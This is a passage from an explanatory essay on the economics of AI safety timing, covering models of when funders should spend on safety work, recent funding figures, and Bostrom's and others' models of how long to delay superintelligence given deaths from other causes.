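Forethought disputes part of this in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, arguing that a longer wait also gives people who care about safety time to gather more resources and understand the problem better before the critical period. Cotton-Barratt's second model allows effort to grow, but neither model accounts for a whole movement becoming wiser.

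### Patient giving

The economist Philip Trammell has made the best-known case for waiting much longer. The 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* starts from compound growth. At 5% a year, $1,000 grows to more than $125,000 in a century and about $17 million in two.

Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, begins with someone who spends a fixed budget alone. If δ is the yearly discount rate and γ measures how quickly extra spending in the same year loses value, the best share of the budget to spend each year is

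(δ + (γ − 1) × r) ÷ γ

When γ is 1, the best spending rate equals δ, so someone who discounts at 1% a year spends 1% of the budget a year whatever the return. A higher return raises the best rate when γ is above 1, because the budget grows back faster and there is less need to save, and lowers it when γ is below 1.

Most causes have several funders, and some are less patient than others. Trammell shows that even a small difference in patience can lead to a complete division of labour. The impatient funder pays for everything until her money runs out, while the patient one invests. The patient funder pays for everything afterwards. This gives the impatient funder an advantage, because she can spend faster than she otherwise would, knowing the other will cover the later years. Trammell finds other possible outcomes, some better for both funders, but this one is the simplest and the only one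 that resembles what would happen in a long game with a definite end.

A patient funder may have to wait a long time before giving. Suppose two funders have equal budgets, γ is 1, and they discount at 10% and 1% a year. The patient funder then gives nothing for 16 years under Trammell's formula. If the impatient funder starts with nine times as much money, the wait is 36 years. A law that forces foundations to pay out a minimum each year can therefore greatly harm a small, patient funder. Trammell finds that, in the limit, such a law is about as bad for the funder as confiscation.

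Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, objects that people who receive cash today could invest it in the same index fund and earn the same return. This is a good objection to delaying cash transfers to poor people, but it applies less to AI safety, where a research group is expected to spend a grant on research rather than invest it. A better objection for AI safety is that a patient funder may never get the chance to spend the money usefully. Trammell's funders face an endless series of years in which money is useful, but most of the benefit of AI safety may depend on what people do before a single event.

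### Cook and Corlouer's schedule

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. She divides her spending between research and influence, meaning the ability to get AI developers to use that research.

The model follows three stocks: money M, research R and influence I. With Cook and Corlouer's central inputs, they change each year as follows, where a prime means the yearly change and x_R and x_I are the amounts spent on research and influence:

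M′ = r × M − x_R − x_I

R′ = x_R^0.3 − 0.03 × R

I′ = c × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

Returns diminish steeply because the exponents on spending are small. Doubling a year's research budget produces only 1.23 times as much new research. Research becomes obsolete at 3% a year, but influence fades much faster, with a half-life of under three years. The factor c falls over time because more groups compete for AI developers' attention.

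Research and influence together make up "preparedness", and the chance of success if AGI arrives in a given year, Q(t), follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness rises. Extra work hardly helps at the bottom of the curve, helps most in the middle, and helps little again near the top. If p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives in year t, the funder maximises

∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

The last factor is a 2% yearly discount for the chance that another catastrophe makes the work useless. On the best schedule, the last dollar spent on research in any year does as much good as the last dollar spent on influence, and as much as a dollar saved for later. Cook and Corlouer search for this schedule numerically and warn that their method doesn't always find it.

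In the model, the funder starts with $4 billion, which grows at 20% a year at first and eventually at 8.5%. The table shows the best average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean a 25%, 10% and 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived immediately, and the curve is flatter in the harder cases.

| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
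| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders spend no more than 3% a year and concluded that they should spend at least 5%, and in some cases up to 35%. Compared with spending a constant 4%, the best schedule raises the funder's discounted chance of success by 39% in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median.

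The exponent of 0.3 also changes the two-date example at the start of this section. If the money buys only research, the best plan is to spend 66% of the fund in 2026 if investments return 5%, and 61% if they return 10%. Doubling the return hardly changes the plan because much of the extra money's effect in 2036 would be lost to diminishing returns on research spending.

The model doesn't account for how many of today's people will still be alive when AGI arrives. For a funder who counts only them, success is worth less the later it comes. If she counts life-years, its value falls by 2% to 3% a year over the next two decades. Adding that to the 2% discount gives 4% to 5%, and Cook and Corlouer found that a 5% discount favours faster spending in the early years. These deaths affect when to spend because money saved for 2040 can help only if AGI hasn't arrived by then.

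### Objections to the schedule

The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". In a later run, he drew nearly all of them at random from wide ranges. The best constant spending rate in that run was 4% to 6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These figures are probably a better guide than the 35%, which requires both a hard problem and an early date.

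One of Trammell's two objections was that a single funder doesn't control the whole budget. A funder who controls only part of it has to predict how other donors will react, as in Trammell's own model, and that can lead to different advice. Trammell didn't know whether treating all the funders as one was accurate enough for AI safety. Cook called the objection fair but thought the simplification worked well enough, because the funders share the goal of avoiding a catastrophe.

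Trammell's other objection concerns the "fire alarm", an optional feature in which funders learn that AGI is close and spend some of their remaining money in a rush. Cook and Corlouer give research spending an exponent of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it, to represent worse returns in a crisis. But the choice of monetary units determines whether the returns are actually worse. At $800 million a year, spending after the alarm is less than a fifth as productive if the units are millions of dollars, and slightly more productive if they are billions. Cook conceded the flaw and said he had not calculated corrected results. The objection doesn't affect the main schedules, which assume no fire alarm, but Trammell thought the model's mistakes were large enough to make its numbers unreliable.

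A reader of the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought the 2% discount was far too high for extinction risks other than AI. Cook and Corlouer intended it to cover lesser catastrophes too. The same reader was puzzled that, in a second version of the model, the most intense work comes after the date AGI is most likely to arrive. Cook and Corlouer explain that resources in that version grow faster than the chance of AGI arriving falls. This is mathematically sound but poor advice for anyone with a good chance of being too late.

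They think the model's biggest weakness is that it leaves out safety research by universities and companies. If these groups do enough, it hardly matters when the funder spends its money.

Precise forecasts may not matter much. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, compared AI timelines with medians of 2027 and 2039. A funder who went from near certainty in the later timeline to near certainty in the earlier one would improve her chance of success by about 40% by switching spending schedules. If her confidence in either timeline changed by less than ten percentage points, switching would gain her almost nothing.

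### Why Dickens's funder spends more slowly

Michael Dickens reaches much lower rates in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*. In his model, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on research and invests the rest. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. Everyone dies if AGI arrives before the funder has paid for enough research. Otherwise, humanity survives and she can spend the remaining money on other good things.

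| Median time to AGI | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% a year in the first decade, then 1–2% |
| About 30 years (2050) | up to 3% a year |
| 100 years | nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Dickens's model differs from Cook and Corlouer's mainly in giving value to money left over when AGI arrives. Their funder gets nothing for leftover money, so her only reason to save is to spend on safety later. In an earlier draft, Dickens also ignored leftover money, and his funder spent a much larger share of the money each decade, in some cases all of it. He changed the model because he thought the draft had made the answer too easy.

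The change is reasonable, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Dickens sets the value of survival equal to the logarithm of the remaining capital, and the value of extinction to zero. As he describes it, this makes the answer depend on the units used for capital, much as it does with Cook and Corlouer's fire alarm. For a funder with $4 billion, losing half the money reduces the value of survival by 3% if capital is measured in dollars, 8% if in millions, and 50% if in billions. Only the 50% reduction would be a strong reason to save.

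Dickens also assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, so his funder can wait until the danger is close. Real funders can't do this if researchers need years of training. He calls it a toy model and mainly trusts the direction of its result. He and Cook and Corlouer agree that a nearer danger justifies faster spending.

### Funding in 2025 and 2026

AI safety funding has risen sharply since these models appeared. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. In 2024 it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The figures for other funders come from *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), and some are best guesses.

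| Funder | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60 million | about $177 million by June |
| Macroscopic | less than a third of the 2026 figure | up to $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $30–40 million | $20–40 million |

Together these funders will probably commit at least $1.3 billion in 2026, though this total may count some money twice. That is about a twentieth of the $23 billion a year that Jones's rough case implies for the United States alone. Some of the money will also be spent after 2026, because Coefficient Giving's total includes grants that last several years, such as $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI.

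The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to spend at least $1 billion this year, according to The Next Web (2026). The table excludes this spending because much of it will go to other causes, such as the life sciences.

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion of new philanthropic assets (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). If donors spent 10% of that each year, they would give nearly $40 billion annually to all causes combined. The estimate depends on both companies going public at high valuations and on donors keeping promises they can still change.

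### The older models with current inputs

Ord's case for putting recruitment before research is weaker if dangerous AI is expected sooner. If effort grows by 20% a year, an hour of recruiting produces nearly a hundred hours of work after 25 years, but only three after six. It is also easier to judge which research will help, because researchers can now study systems that may closely resemble the dangerous ones. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord now stresses that nobody can pin down the date and that people should plan a portfolio of work around that uncertainty, so some recruiting still makes sense.

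The change is larger for Cotton-Barratt. His colleagues thought AI was about a fifth as likely to come within 20 years as in the 50 years after that. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's experts now consider the two periods nearly equally likely, and Metaculus forecasters put far more weight on the next 20 years. If the two periods are equally likely and his other medians are unchanged, work on the early danger is 15 times as valuable as work on the later one in his first model and 3 times as valuable in his second, so the models no longer give different answers about which danger deserves more work.

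In Trammell's model, everyone's discount rate rises by the yearly chance that AI makes further giving useless. If the median date for this is six years away, the increase is about 11.6 percentage points. The patient funder then waits only three and a half years before giving anything, instead of 16, because this shared risk is much larger than the difference in patience between funders.

Cook and Corlouer's earliest median, 2030, was eight years away when they wrote. The Metaculus date is only six years away, which suggests spending at least 25% to 35% a year. The experts' median of 2050 is 24 years away, between Cook and Corlouer's two later columns, and suggests 5% to 18%. Their $4 billion starting sum is also out of date. They based it on total wealth of $32 billion among donors in the effective altruism movement. More than half of that was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, which collapsed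 the month after they wrote. The field has since found other money, and in their model a richer funder spends a larger share of its money. With Dickens's inputs, even a median within ten years gives only about 5% a year.

Actual spending has moved in the same direction. In a piece published by Stanford PACS, the university's philanthropy centre, Cari Tuna writes that she and Moskovitz are approaching a "spend-down rate", at which they would eventually give away their whole fortune.

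### The dispute over waiting for the intelligence explosion

MacAskill and Davidson's case for saving depends on very high returns. If a fund grows tenfold, waiting is worthwhile even with nearly a 90% chance that the opportunity to spend it closes first, provided that each dollar still achieves as much. They also deny that AGI is a hard deadline for spending. In their discussion for Forethought, they argue that organisations could grow much faster during an intelligence explosion because AI workers could replace scarce human staff. They also argue that donors who move quickly would find bargains that large institutions miss.

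Carol N replies that each dollar will achieve far less later, because other donors own the same stocks. In her example, a donor could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all funding. If the donor waits until that money has grown tenfold to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that others are waiting to give will have grown to $1 trillion, and the donor will provide only about 1% of the total. If impact is proportional to the share of funding, waiting reduces it fiftyfold. With Cook and Corlouer's exponent for research, impact falls to about an eighth.

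The case for waiting depends heavily on how much of the new money reaches AI safety. Suppose a tenth of the estimated $40 billion a year goes there, and that this amount grows tenfold along with AI share prices. Yearly funding would then be about 30 times the 2026 level. A donor who waited, and whose fund also grew tenfold, would achieve a third as much as by giving now if only the donor's share of total funding matters, and about nine tenths as much with Cook and Corlouer's exponent. In the second case, a modest improvement in what money can buy would justify waiting.

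Money may also be a poor substitute for time. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than the same amount in two years. It is funding groups now partly so that they can use later donations well, but it says its main constraint is its own shortage of staff. *We need unhobbled donors*, an essay by someone who works on AI safety policy and communications, urges smaller donors to give before the new money arrives, particularly to projects that the largest funders won't support. MacAskill says his argument might fail if good philanthropy depends on real-world lessons that people can only learn one after another, however much AI labour is available. He and Davidson also think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

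The disagreement is partly about what the money is for. In a passage quoted under Carol N's post, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the case for saving "bonkers". He argues that by the time the donor spends the money, everyone will be dead, humanity will have lost control, or things will be going well and funding will be plentiful. Carol N answers that MacAskill thinks some futures in which humanity survives would be enormously better than others, so he puts more weight on improving those futures than on preventing extinction. Someone whose main concern is the survival of people alive today has less reason to share that priority and gains nothing from a fund that pays out after a catastrophe.

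Saving for a long time brings other risks. A donor's values may change, so MacAskill and Davidson suggest handing the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a fixed constitution. The investments may also fail. The Next Web points out that if AI shares fell, safety budgets would shrink just as the case for checking AI systems grew stronger. That is most worrying if an accident causes the fall. If shares fall because progress has slowed, the danger is probably further away, and the donor has more time to rebuild the fund.

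## Delaying AI to make it safer while people die of other causes

Governments and developers can make AI safer by spending money, and also by delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, so that researchers have longer to make it safe. Some people who die of other causes during the delay would otherwise have lived to receive medical treatments that such AI might bring. These deaths count against waiting because delaying AI moves the date of a possible catastrophe, unlike investing money to spend later.

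Suppose that a launch in 2026 would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that each further year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Waiting one year cuts the risk to 18%. With 8.3 billion people alive, that saves 166 million lives in expectation, while about 60 million of those people die of other causes. After thirteen years the risk is down to 5%. Another year then saves only about 37 million lives, while roughly twice as many people die of other causes. The best launch date is therefore somewhere between 2027 and 2039.

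### Bostrom's model

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 with it. A launch that kills everyone with probability x then raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The limit would rise to 67% if those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now.

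His next model lets the launch wait. Before it, everyone faces a constant hazard of death m0 of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. After a successful launch, the hazard drops to m1, which is 1/1,400. The launch risk starts at p0 and falls at a rate r, so after t years it is p0 × e^(−rt). A person's expected years of life are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0t)) ÷ m0 + e^(−m0t) × (1 − p0e^(−rt)) ÷ m1

The first term is the number of years lived before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

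To find the best date, compare launching now with launching slightly later. If the current risk is P, waiting removes risk at a rate of r × P. It also gives each person some ordinary life before the launch, worth m1 when measured against a life of 1,400 years. The cost is the hazard m0 of dying before a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − P. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gains equal the cost:

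r × P + m1 = m0 × (1 − P)

The launch should therefore happen when the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + r). The time this takes is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) ÷ (m0 − m1)]

If the risk is already below that level, the model recommends launching at once.

In the example above, p0 is 20% and the risk falls by a tenth each year, so r is 0.105. The risk has to fall to 18.6%, which takes about eight months. Waiting that long raises life expectancy only from 1,120 years to about 1,121.

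Slower safety progress can justify a longer wait or no wait at all. In Bostrom's model, with a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is 3.9 years if research halves the risk every year and 9.4 years if it cuts the risk by a tenth every year. If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately, because the share of people dying each year would exceed the yearly fall in risk. Bostrom finds that long delays are best only when the starting risk is very high and progress is neither very fast nor negligible.

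### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds pure time preference at a rate ρ (rho), and quality weights q0 and q1 for a year of life before and after AI. The launch should now wait until the risk has fallen to

[m0 + ρ − (q0 ÷ q1) × (m1 + ρ)] ÷ (m0 + ρ + r)

If life after AI is longer but no better, discounting at 3% a year lengthens the delay in the example from eight months to 2.6 years. Discounting greatly reduces the value of the extra life, because most of it is centuries away. It has less effect on the years that people would lose in a failed launch, because those years are closer.

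If life after AI is twice as good as life before it, discounting has the opposite effect and shortens the best delay, from about six months without discounting to zero at a 3% rate. The better life would start as soon as the launch succeeded, so someone who dislikes waiting would launch sooner. With these rates of death and safety progress, discounting brings the launch forward whenever life after AI is more than 23% better than life before it.

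Even an infinitely good future wouldn't always justify launching immediately. With a 3% discount rate and 10% safety progress, an immediate launch is justified only if the risk is no higher than 34%. Above that, the improved chance of reaching the good future outweighs the losses from death and discounting during the wait.

People may also care less about their thousandth year than about their fortieth. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He represents this caution with a risk aversion of 0.26, taken from health economics, so doubling someone's remaining lifespan makes it only 1.67 times as valuable. Someone with these preferences would accept up to a 40% risk of death to double their remaining lifespan, compared with 50% for someone who values every year equally. In the example with discounting and a better life,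 adding this risk aversion moves the best launch date from now to about a year from now.

Without discounting, a risk aversion of 0.26 implies that someone with 40 years left would accept about a 90% risk of death to have 960 years instead. Haggstrom thinks most people are far more cautious, and doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Estimates of risk aversion based on ordinary lifespans may be a poor guide to choices about living a thousand years.

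### Rushing to AGI and then pausing

Safety research may speed up once researchers can study the system they are worried about. Bostrom therefore separates the years before AGI exists from any pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to progress very fast in the first weeks or months of the pause, fast for about another year, and more slowly after that because researchers will have solved the easier problems.

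A simple case shows why this favours a short pause. Suppose AGI arrives with a 20% risk, which research halves in the first year and then reduces by only 5% a year. Under the basic model, progress as fast as the first year's justifies the deaths during a pause as long as the risk is above 3.4%. The risk stays well above that level all year, so waiting is worthwhile. Once progress slows, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk is above 32%. By then it is only 10%, so the best pause is exactly one year.

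Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten the time before AGI exists. In many of his scenarios this is the best choice, because safety improves fastest once AGI exists. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to reach AGI quickly and then be ready to slow down before deploying it fully.

This advice is dangerous if the pause never happens. A government that speeds up development and then finds that no company will wait gets the higher risk without the rapid gains in safety. Bostrom observes that only a few months separate the leading developers. A developer with a six-month lead could not pause for a year without letting a competitor catch up.

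Testing could help decide how long a pause should last. In another version of the model, the launch risk at the start of the pause is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Just before the first test, the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. The best plan is to launch early after repeated passes and keep working after failures, so the length of the pause can't be fixed in advance. This plan works only if the people in charge are willing to delay the launch when a test fails.

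### How many people really die during a delay

Real deaths run at only about a third of the 2.5% hazard. On Bostrom's own daily figure, about 0.76% of humanity dies each year.

His model uses the single number m0 for two purposes. When the choice is between launching now and never launching, m0 sets how many years people would have without AI, and 1/40 is reasonable. But m0 also sets how many people die before a delayed launch, and using 1/40 to decide how long to wait makes waiting look worse than it is.

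Version 1.0 of the paper tests two other hazards, neither close to the present death rate. One is 1/1,400, for a world where medicine has already improved dramatically, and the other is 1/20, for a world that near-AGI systems have made more dangerous.

At a constant death rate of 0.76% a year, the best delay in the example rises from eight months to 11.3 years. That is slightly too long, because people alive today will age, and United Nations figures imply that their death rate will rise to around 0.9% a year in the mid-2030s. With this rising rate, the same formula gives a delay of about nine and a half years and a launch risk of 7.4%.

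The left-hand column below applies the formulas from Bostrom's paper. The right-hand column comes from this recalculation, which is not in the paper. Both start with a risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, and each row adds one assumption to the row above.

| What the model includes | Best delay, 2.5% hazard | Best delay, UN survival figures |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.5 years |
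| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11 years |
| Life twice as good after AI | none | 2.4 years |
| Risk aversion of 0.26 | 1 year | 4.6 years |

The correction lengthens the delay in every row. It matters less in the last two because waiting in those rows also postpones a better life, and that loss doesn't depend on the death rate.

In the first row, the extra wait reduces expected deaths from nearly 1.6 billion to about 1.2 billion. If AI launches after eight months, about 40 million people have died of other causes by then, and a catastrophe kills about 1.5 billion in expectation. If it launches after nine and a half years, about 610 million people alive today have died of other causes, but the expected toll from a catastrophe falls to 570 million.

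The choice of death rate can matter less with other starting points. If the risk is only 5% and falls by a tenth each year, launching immediately is best with either rate. If it starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, launching immediately is best under the 2.5% hazard, but waiting about 11 years is best under the UN figures. In the two-phase example, the best pause is one year with either rate. But if progress after the first year were 10% instead of 5%, the best pause under the UN figures would be about five years.

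### Old people and young people

An average delay obscures the conflict between old and young people over how long to wait. If safety work removes a tenth of the launch risk each year and people care only about how long they live, another year's wait is worthwhile for a 90-year-old Japanese man, who has a 15% chance of dying within a year, only if the launch risk is above about 60%. For a 36-year-old man in a Polish town, whose chance of dying is 0.19%, the threshold is about 1%.

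Bostrom argues that sick, poor and unhappy people should also prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and more to gain. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, would therefore choose a shorter delay than someone who weighs everyone equally.

This depends on which people count as worse off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, a life is more or less complete at about seventy, so the young have the most to lose. That would make the best delay considerably longer. He rejects the view, arguing that old age seems to add little now because it so often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

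In this model, a delay need not lead each generation to postpone the launch again, because the decision depends on the current risk and the planned wait gets shorter as that risk falls. New births do push the launch back somewhat, because they keep the population's death rate lower than that of people alive in 2026. A planner who recalculated in 2036 for everyone alive at that date would wait roughly one more year. Bostrom describes how people could still put off the launch every time the date arrives, because they dread an immediate danger much more than a distant one.

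### What existing people care about

Even if only people alive today count, many of them want their grandchildren to live and humanity to continue. Bostrom expects the effects of concern for relatives on when people want AI launched to roughly cancel out. An old woman may want a later launch for the sake of her grandson, who has many years to lose, while he may want an earlier one for her sake, because she won't live much longer.

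Haggstrom objects that this calculation covers only concern for people who already exist, while he also cares about later generations. Even modest concern for them lengthens the best delay. If each person values humanity's survival as much as another 1,400 years of their own life, the best delay in the basic example rises from eight months to seven years with the 2.5% hazard, and from nine and a half years to about 15 with the UN figures.

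One reply is that people's behaviour shows little concern for the distant future, since birth rates are falling and governments spend far more on current citizens than on future generations. But someone can have no children, give no thought to the year 3000 and still be horrified by the prospect of human extinction.

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the launch risk can also be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, his first calculation treats two very different launches as equally good. The first has a 97% chance of killing everyone and otherwise gives everyone 1,400 years of life. The second is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. Most people would find the second monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about later generations has a reason to prefer it, because the survivors could have children and rebuild.

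A defender can answer that 97% is only the point at which life expectancy stops rising, not a level of risk that anyone should accept. Killing people deliberately may also be morally different from allowing a risky technology to go ahead, and the two launches distribute their harms differently. These are fair points about the first calculation, but the later models have the same structure. Launching at a risk of 18.6% scores the same as a launch that is certain to kill 18.6% of humanity, about 1.5 billion people. Risk aversion about lifespans lowers the acceptable percentage, but the two kinds of launch still score the same.

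The comparison with surgery has a related weakness. A patient with heart disease chooses whether to have the operation, but a company that launches superintelligence makes the choice for everyone. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, but that requiring everyone's consent would be too much to ask, since it would amount to a ban. A majority vote would still expose the minority to a risk they had refused. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent, though he says his analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy.

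### Longer lives without superintelligence

The case for haste assumes that most people alive today will die at normal ages unless superintelligence arrives. Other medical advances might change that, and Bostrom gives the example of treatments that cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then expose people to about as much risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now.

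If medicine lowered the hazard to 1/1,400 before the launch, superintelligence would add no years of life, so someone who cared only about length of life would have no reason to launch while any risk remained. If life after AI were twice as good, the best delay in the running example would be about five and a half years at a 3% discount rate and nearly 11 at 1.5%. In Bostrom's two-phase version, the change is smaller at 3% because most of the safety gains come early in the pause.

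He doesn't estimate how likely such medicine is. He thinks near-AGI systems probably wouldn't reduce deaths quickly, since new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people. The same obstacles could slow the treatments that superintelligence invents, but the main model assumes everyone benefits the moment superintelligence launches. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the best delay with the 2.5% hazard would rise from eight months to about 11 years.

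### Jones on growth and mortality

In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. Houlden explains the argument for non-economists and extends it in *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024). In the simplest version, society chooses how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year brings extra growth and a fixed chance of extinction, and both stop when society switches the AI off.

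The best time to switch the AI off is when the value of a year of life, as a multiple of yearly consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the extinction risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about six times average consumption. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, society should run it until a year of life is worth ten times consumption. With a risk aversion of 1, reaching that point takes 40 years, and humanity has a 67% chance of surviving. With a risk aversion of 2, it takes only four and a half years, and the chance of survival is 96%, because extra consumption soon adds little to people's wellbeing. At a 2% yearly risk, society should never switch the AI on, because the ratio of growth to risk is five and a year of life is already worth six times consumption.

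Longer lives change the answer because they are the same kind of benefit as the one society is risking. A cautious person gets little from a tenfold rise in income but still gains a great deal from living longer. For someone with a 1% yearly hazard of death who discounts at 1%, halving the hazard raises the discounted value of the life ahead from 50 years to 67. That is enough to justify up to a 25% risk of immediate death, even if income adds nothing. Jones finds that society should tolerate much more risk from AI if AI lowers mortality, even for people whose wellbeing has an upper limit.

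Houlden makes the tradeoff more realistic by adding growth of 2% a year without AI and the option of a six-month pause. The growth lowers the benefit of running AI, and in one case it reduces the best running time from 37 years to 15. The pause cuts the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. It improves welfare only when risk aversion is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. The gain is at most 3.27% of the value of the future, and the losses in other cases are around 0.4%. A coding error affected a further table on the best length of pause. With the error corrected, pausing is best in some cases where the original results did not favor it.

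These calculations leave out the lives that AI might save, so they can't be compared directly with Bostrom's. But they suggest that the argument for accepting a high risk depends mostly on the promise of longer life. Without that promise, only people who place a high value on ever greater consumption have reason to accept such a risk.

### The impersonal case for a long delay

On an impersonal view, births make up for ordinary deaths, so the harm in delaying AI is the chance that something else ends humanity first. Bostrom points to a 2021 model in which Binder weighs that chance against the danger of launching AI.

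If the yearly background risk of extinction is M, the chance that humanity survives both that risk and the launch is e^(−Mt) × (1 − p0e^(−rt)). The best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to M ÷ (M + r). This is almost the same rule as before, but it uses humanity's risk of extinction instead of each person's risk of death.

| Yearly cost of waiting | Launch when the risk reaches | Best delay |
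|---|---|---|
| 2.5% hazard of death | 18.6% | 8 months |
| Deaths among people alive today, UN figures | 7.4% | 9.5 years |
| 1% hazard of extinction | 8.7% | 8 years |
| 0.1% hazard of extinction | 0.9% | 29 years |

The impersonal view therefore favours a long delay only if the world is fairly safe during the delay. At a background risk of 1% a year, the best delay on this view is slightly shorter than on the person-affecting calculation. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays to technology can be best on an impersonal view if they reduce existential risk.

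The same rule suggests that safety research can backfire. A government that fears losing a war might act as if its yearly hazard were 2%, and would launch once the risk fell below 16%. If a new technique lowered the risk from 25% to 15%, that government would launch, even though humanity would do better to keep waiting.

Some opponents of delay argue that the impersonal case for it depends on a preference for the human species. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, but AI systems that replaced humanity might build one. If they were conscious and lived good lives, an impartial utilitarian would have to count those lives too. On this view, without a preference for humans, the main question is what happens to people alive today, who might gain more from earlier medical progress than they lose from a modest risk.

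The argument works only if an AI civilisation would be almost as valuable as ours. If its expected value is half that of a human future and the background risk is 0.1%, the best delay falls from 29 years to about 22. At nine tenths, the best delay is still about seven years. Nobody knows whether such systems would be conscious or would value anything worth having, so an expected value close to ours is hard to defend. The argument can fall back on the interests of people alive today, but those interests still support waiting several years if the launch risk is 20% and safety work makes steady progress.

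### Calls for a pause

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI and on research into better AI algorithms. Bostrom opposes an indefinite ban, but part of the disagreement is about the size of the risk. If a launch now had a 95% chance of killing everyone and safety work removed a tenth of the risk each year, people alive today would do best to wait about 21 years on the UN survival figures. If safety work removed only 1% a year, the best wait would be nearly 40 years. Someone who shares the book's pessimism can therefore support a very long delay while giving no weight to future generations.

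A real pause could also go wrong. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways, including secret military programmes, a control system that becomes oppressive, and progress in computer chips that makes AI advance abruptly once the pause ends. He also worries that a temporary halt could become permanent.

The risk that a delay becomes a permanent ban can outweigh the benefit of waiting. In the example with UN survival figures, the nine-and-a-half-year delay raises life expectancy from 1,120 years to about 1,211, while a permanent ban would leave it at the current 47. If the delay had more than about an 8% chance of becoming permanent, people who wanted only to live as long as possible would do better to launch superintelligence immediately. On an impersonal view, a permanent ban might be less bad, since people could still live good lives without superintelligence for as long as humanity survived.

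The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on who imposes it. A leading developer that pauses on its own can wait only until a competitor catches up, so its pause ends by itself but is probably too short. A government moratorium could last longer, though it might exempt the armed forces. A worldwide treaty could stop development everywhere, but that would leave no country to restart it. Bostrom sees some promise in a narrower agreement, under which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle.
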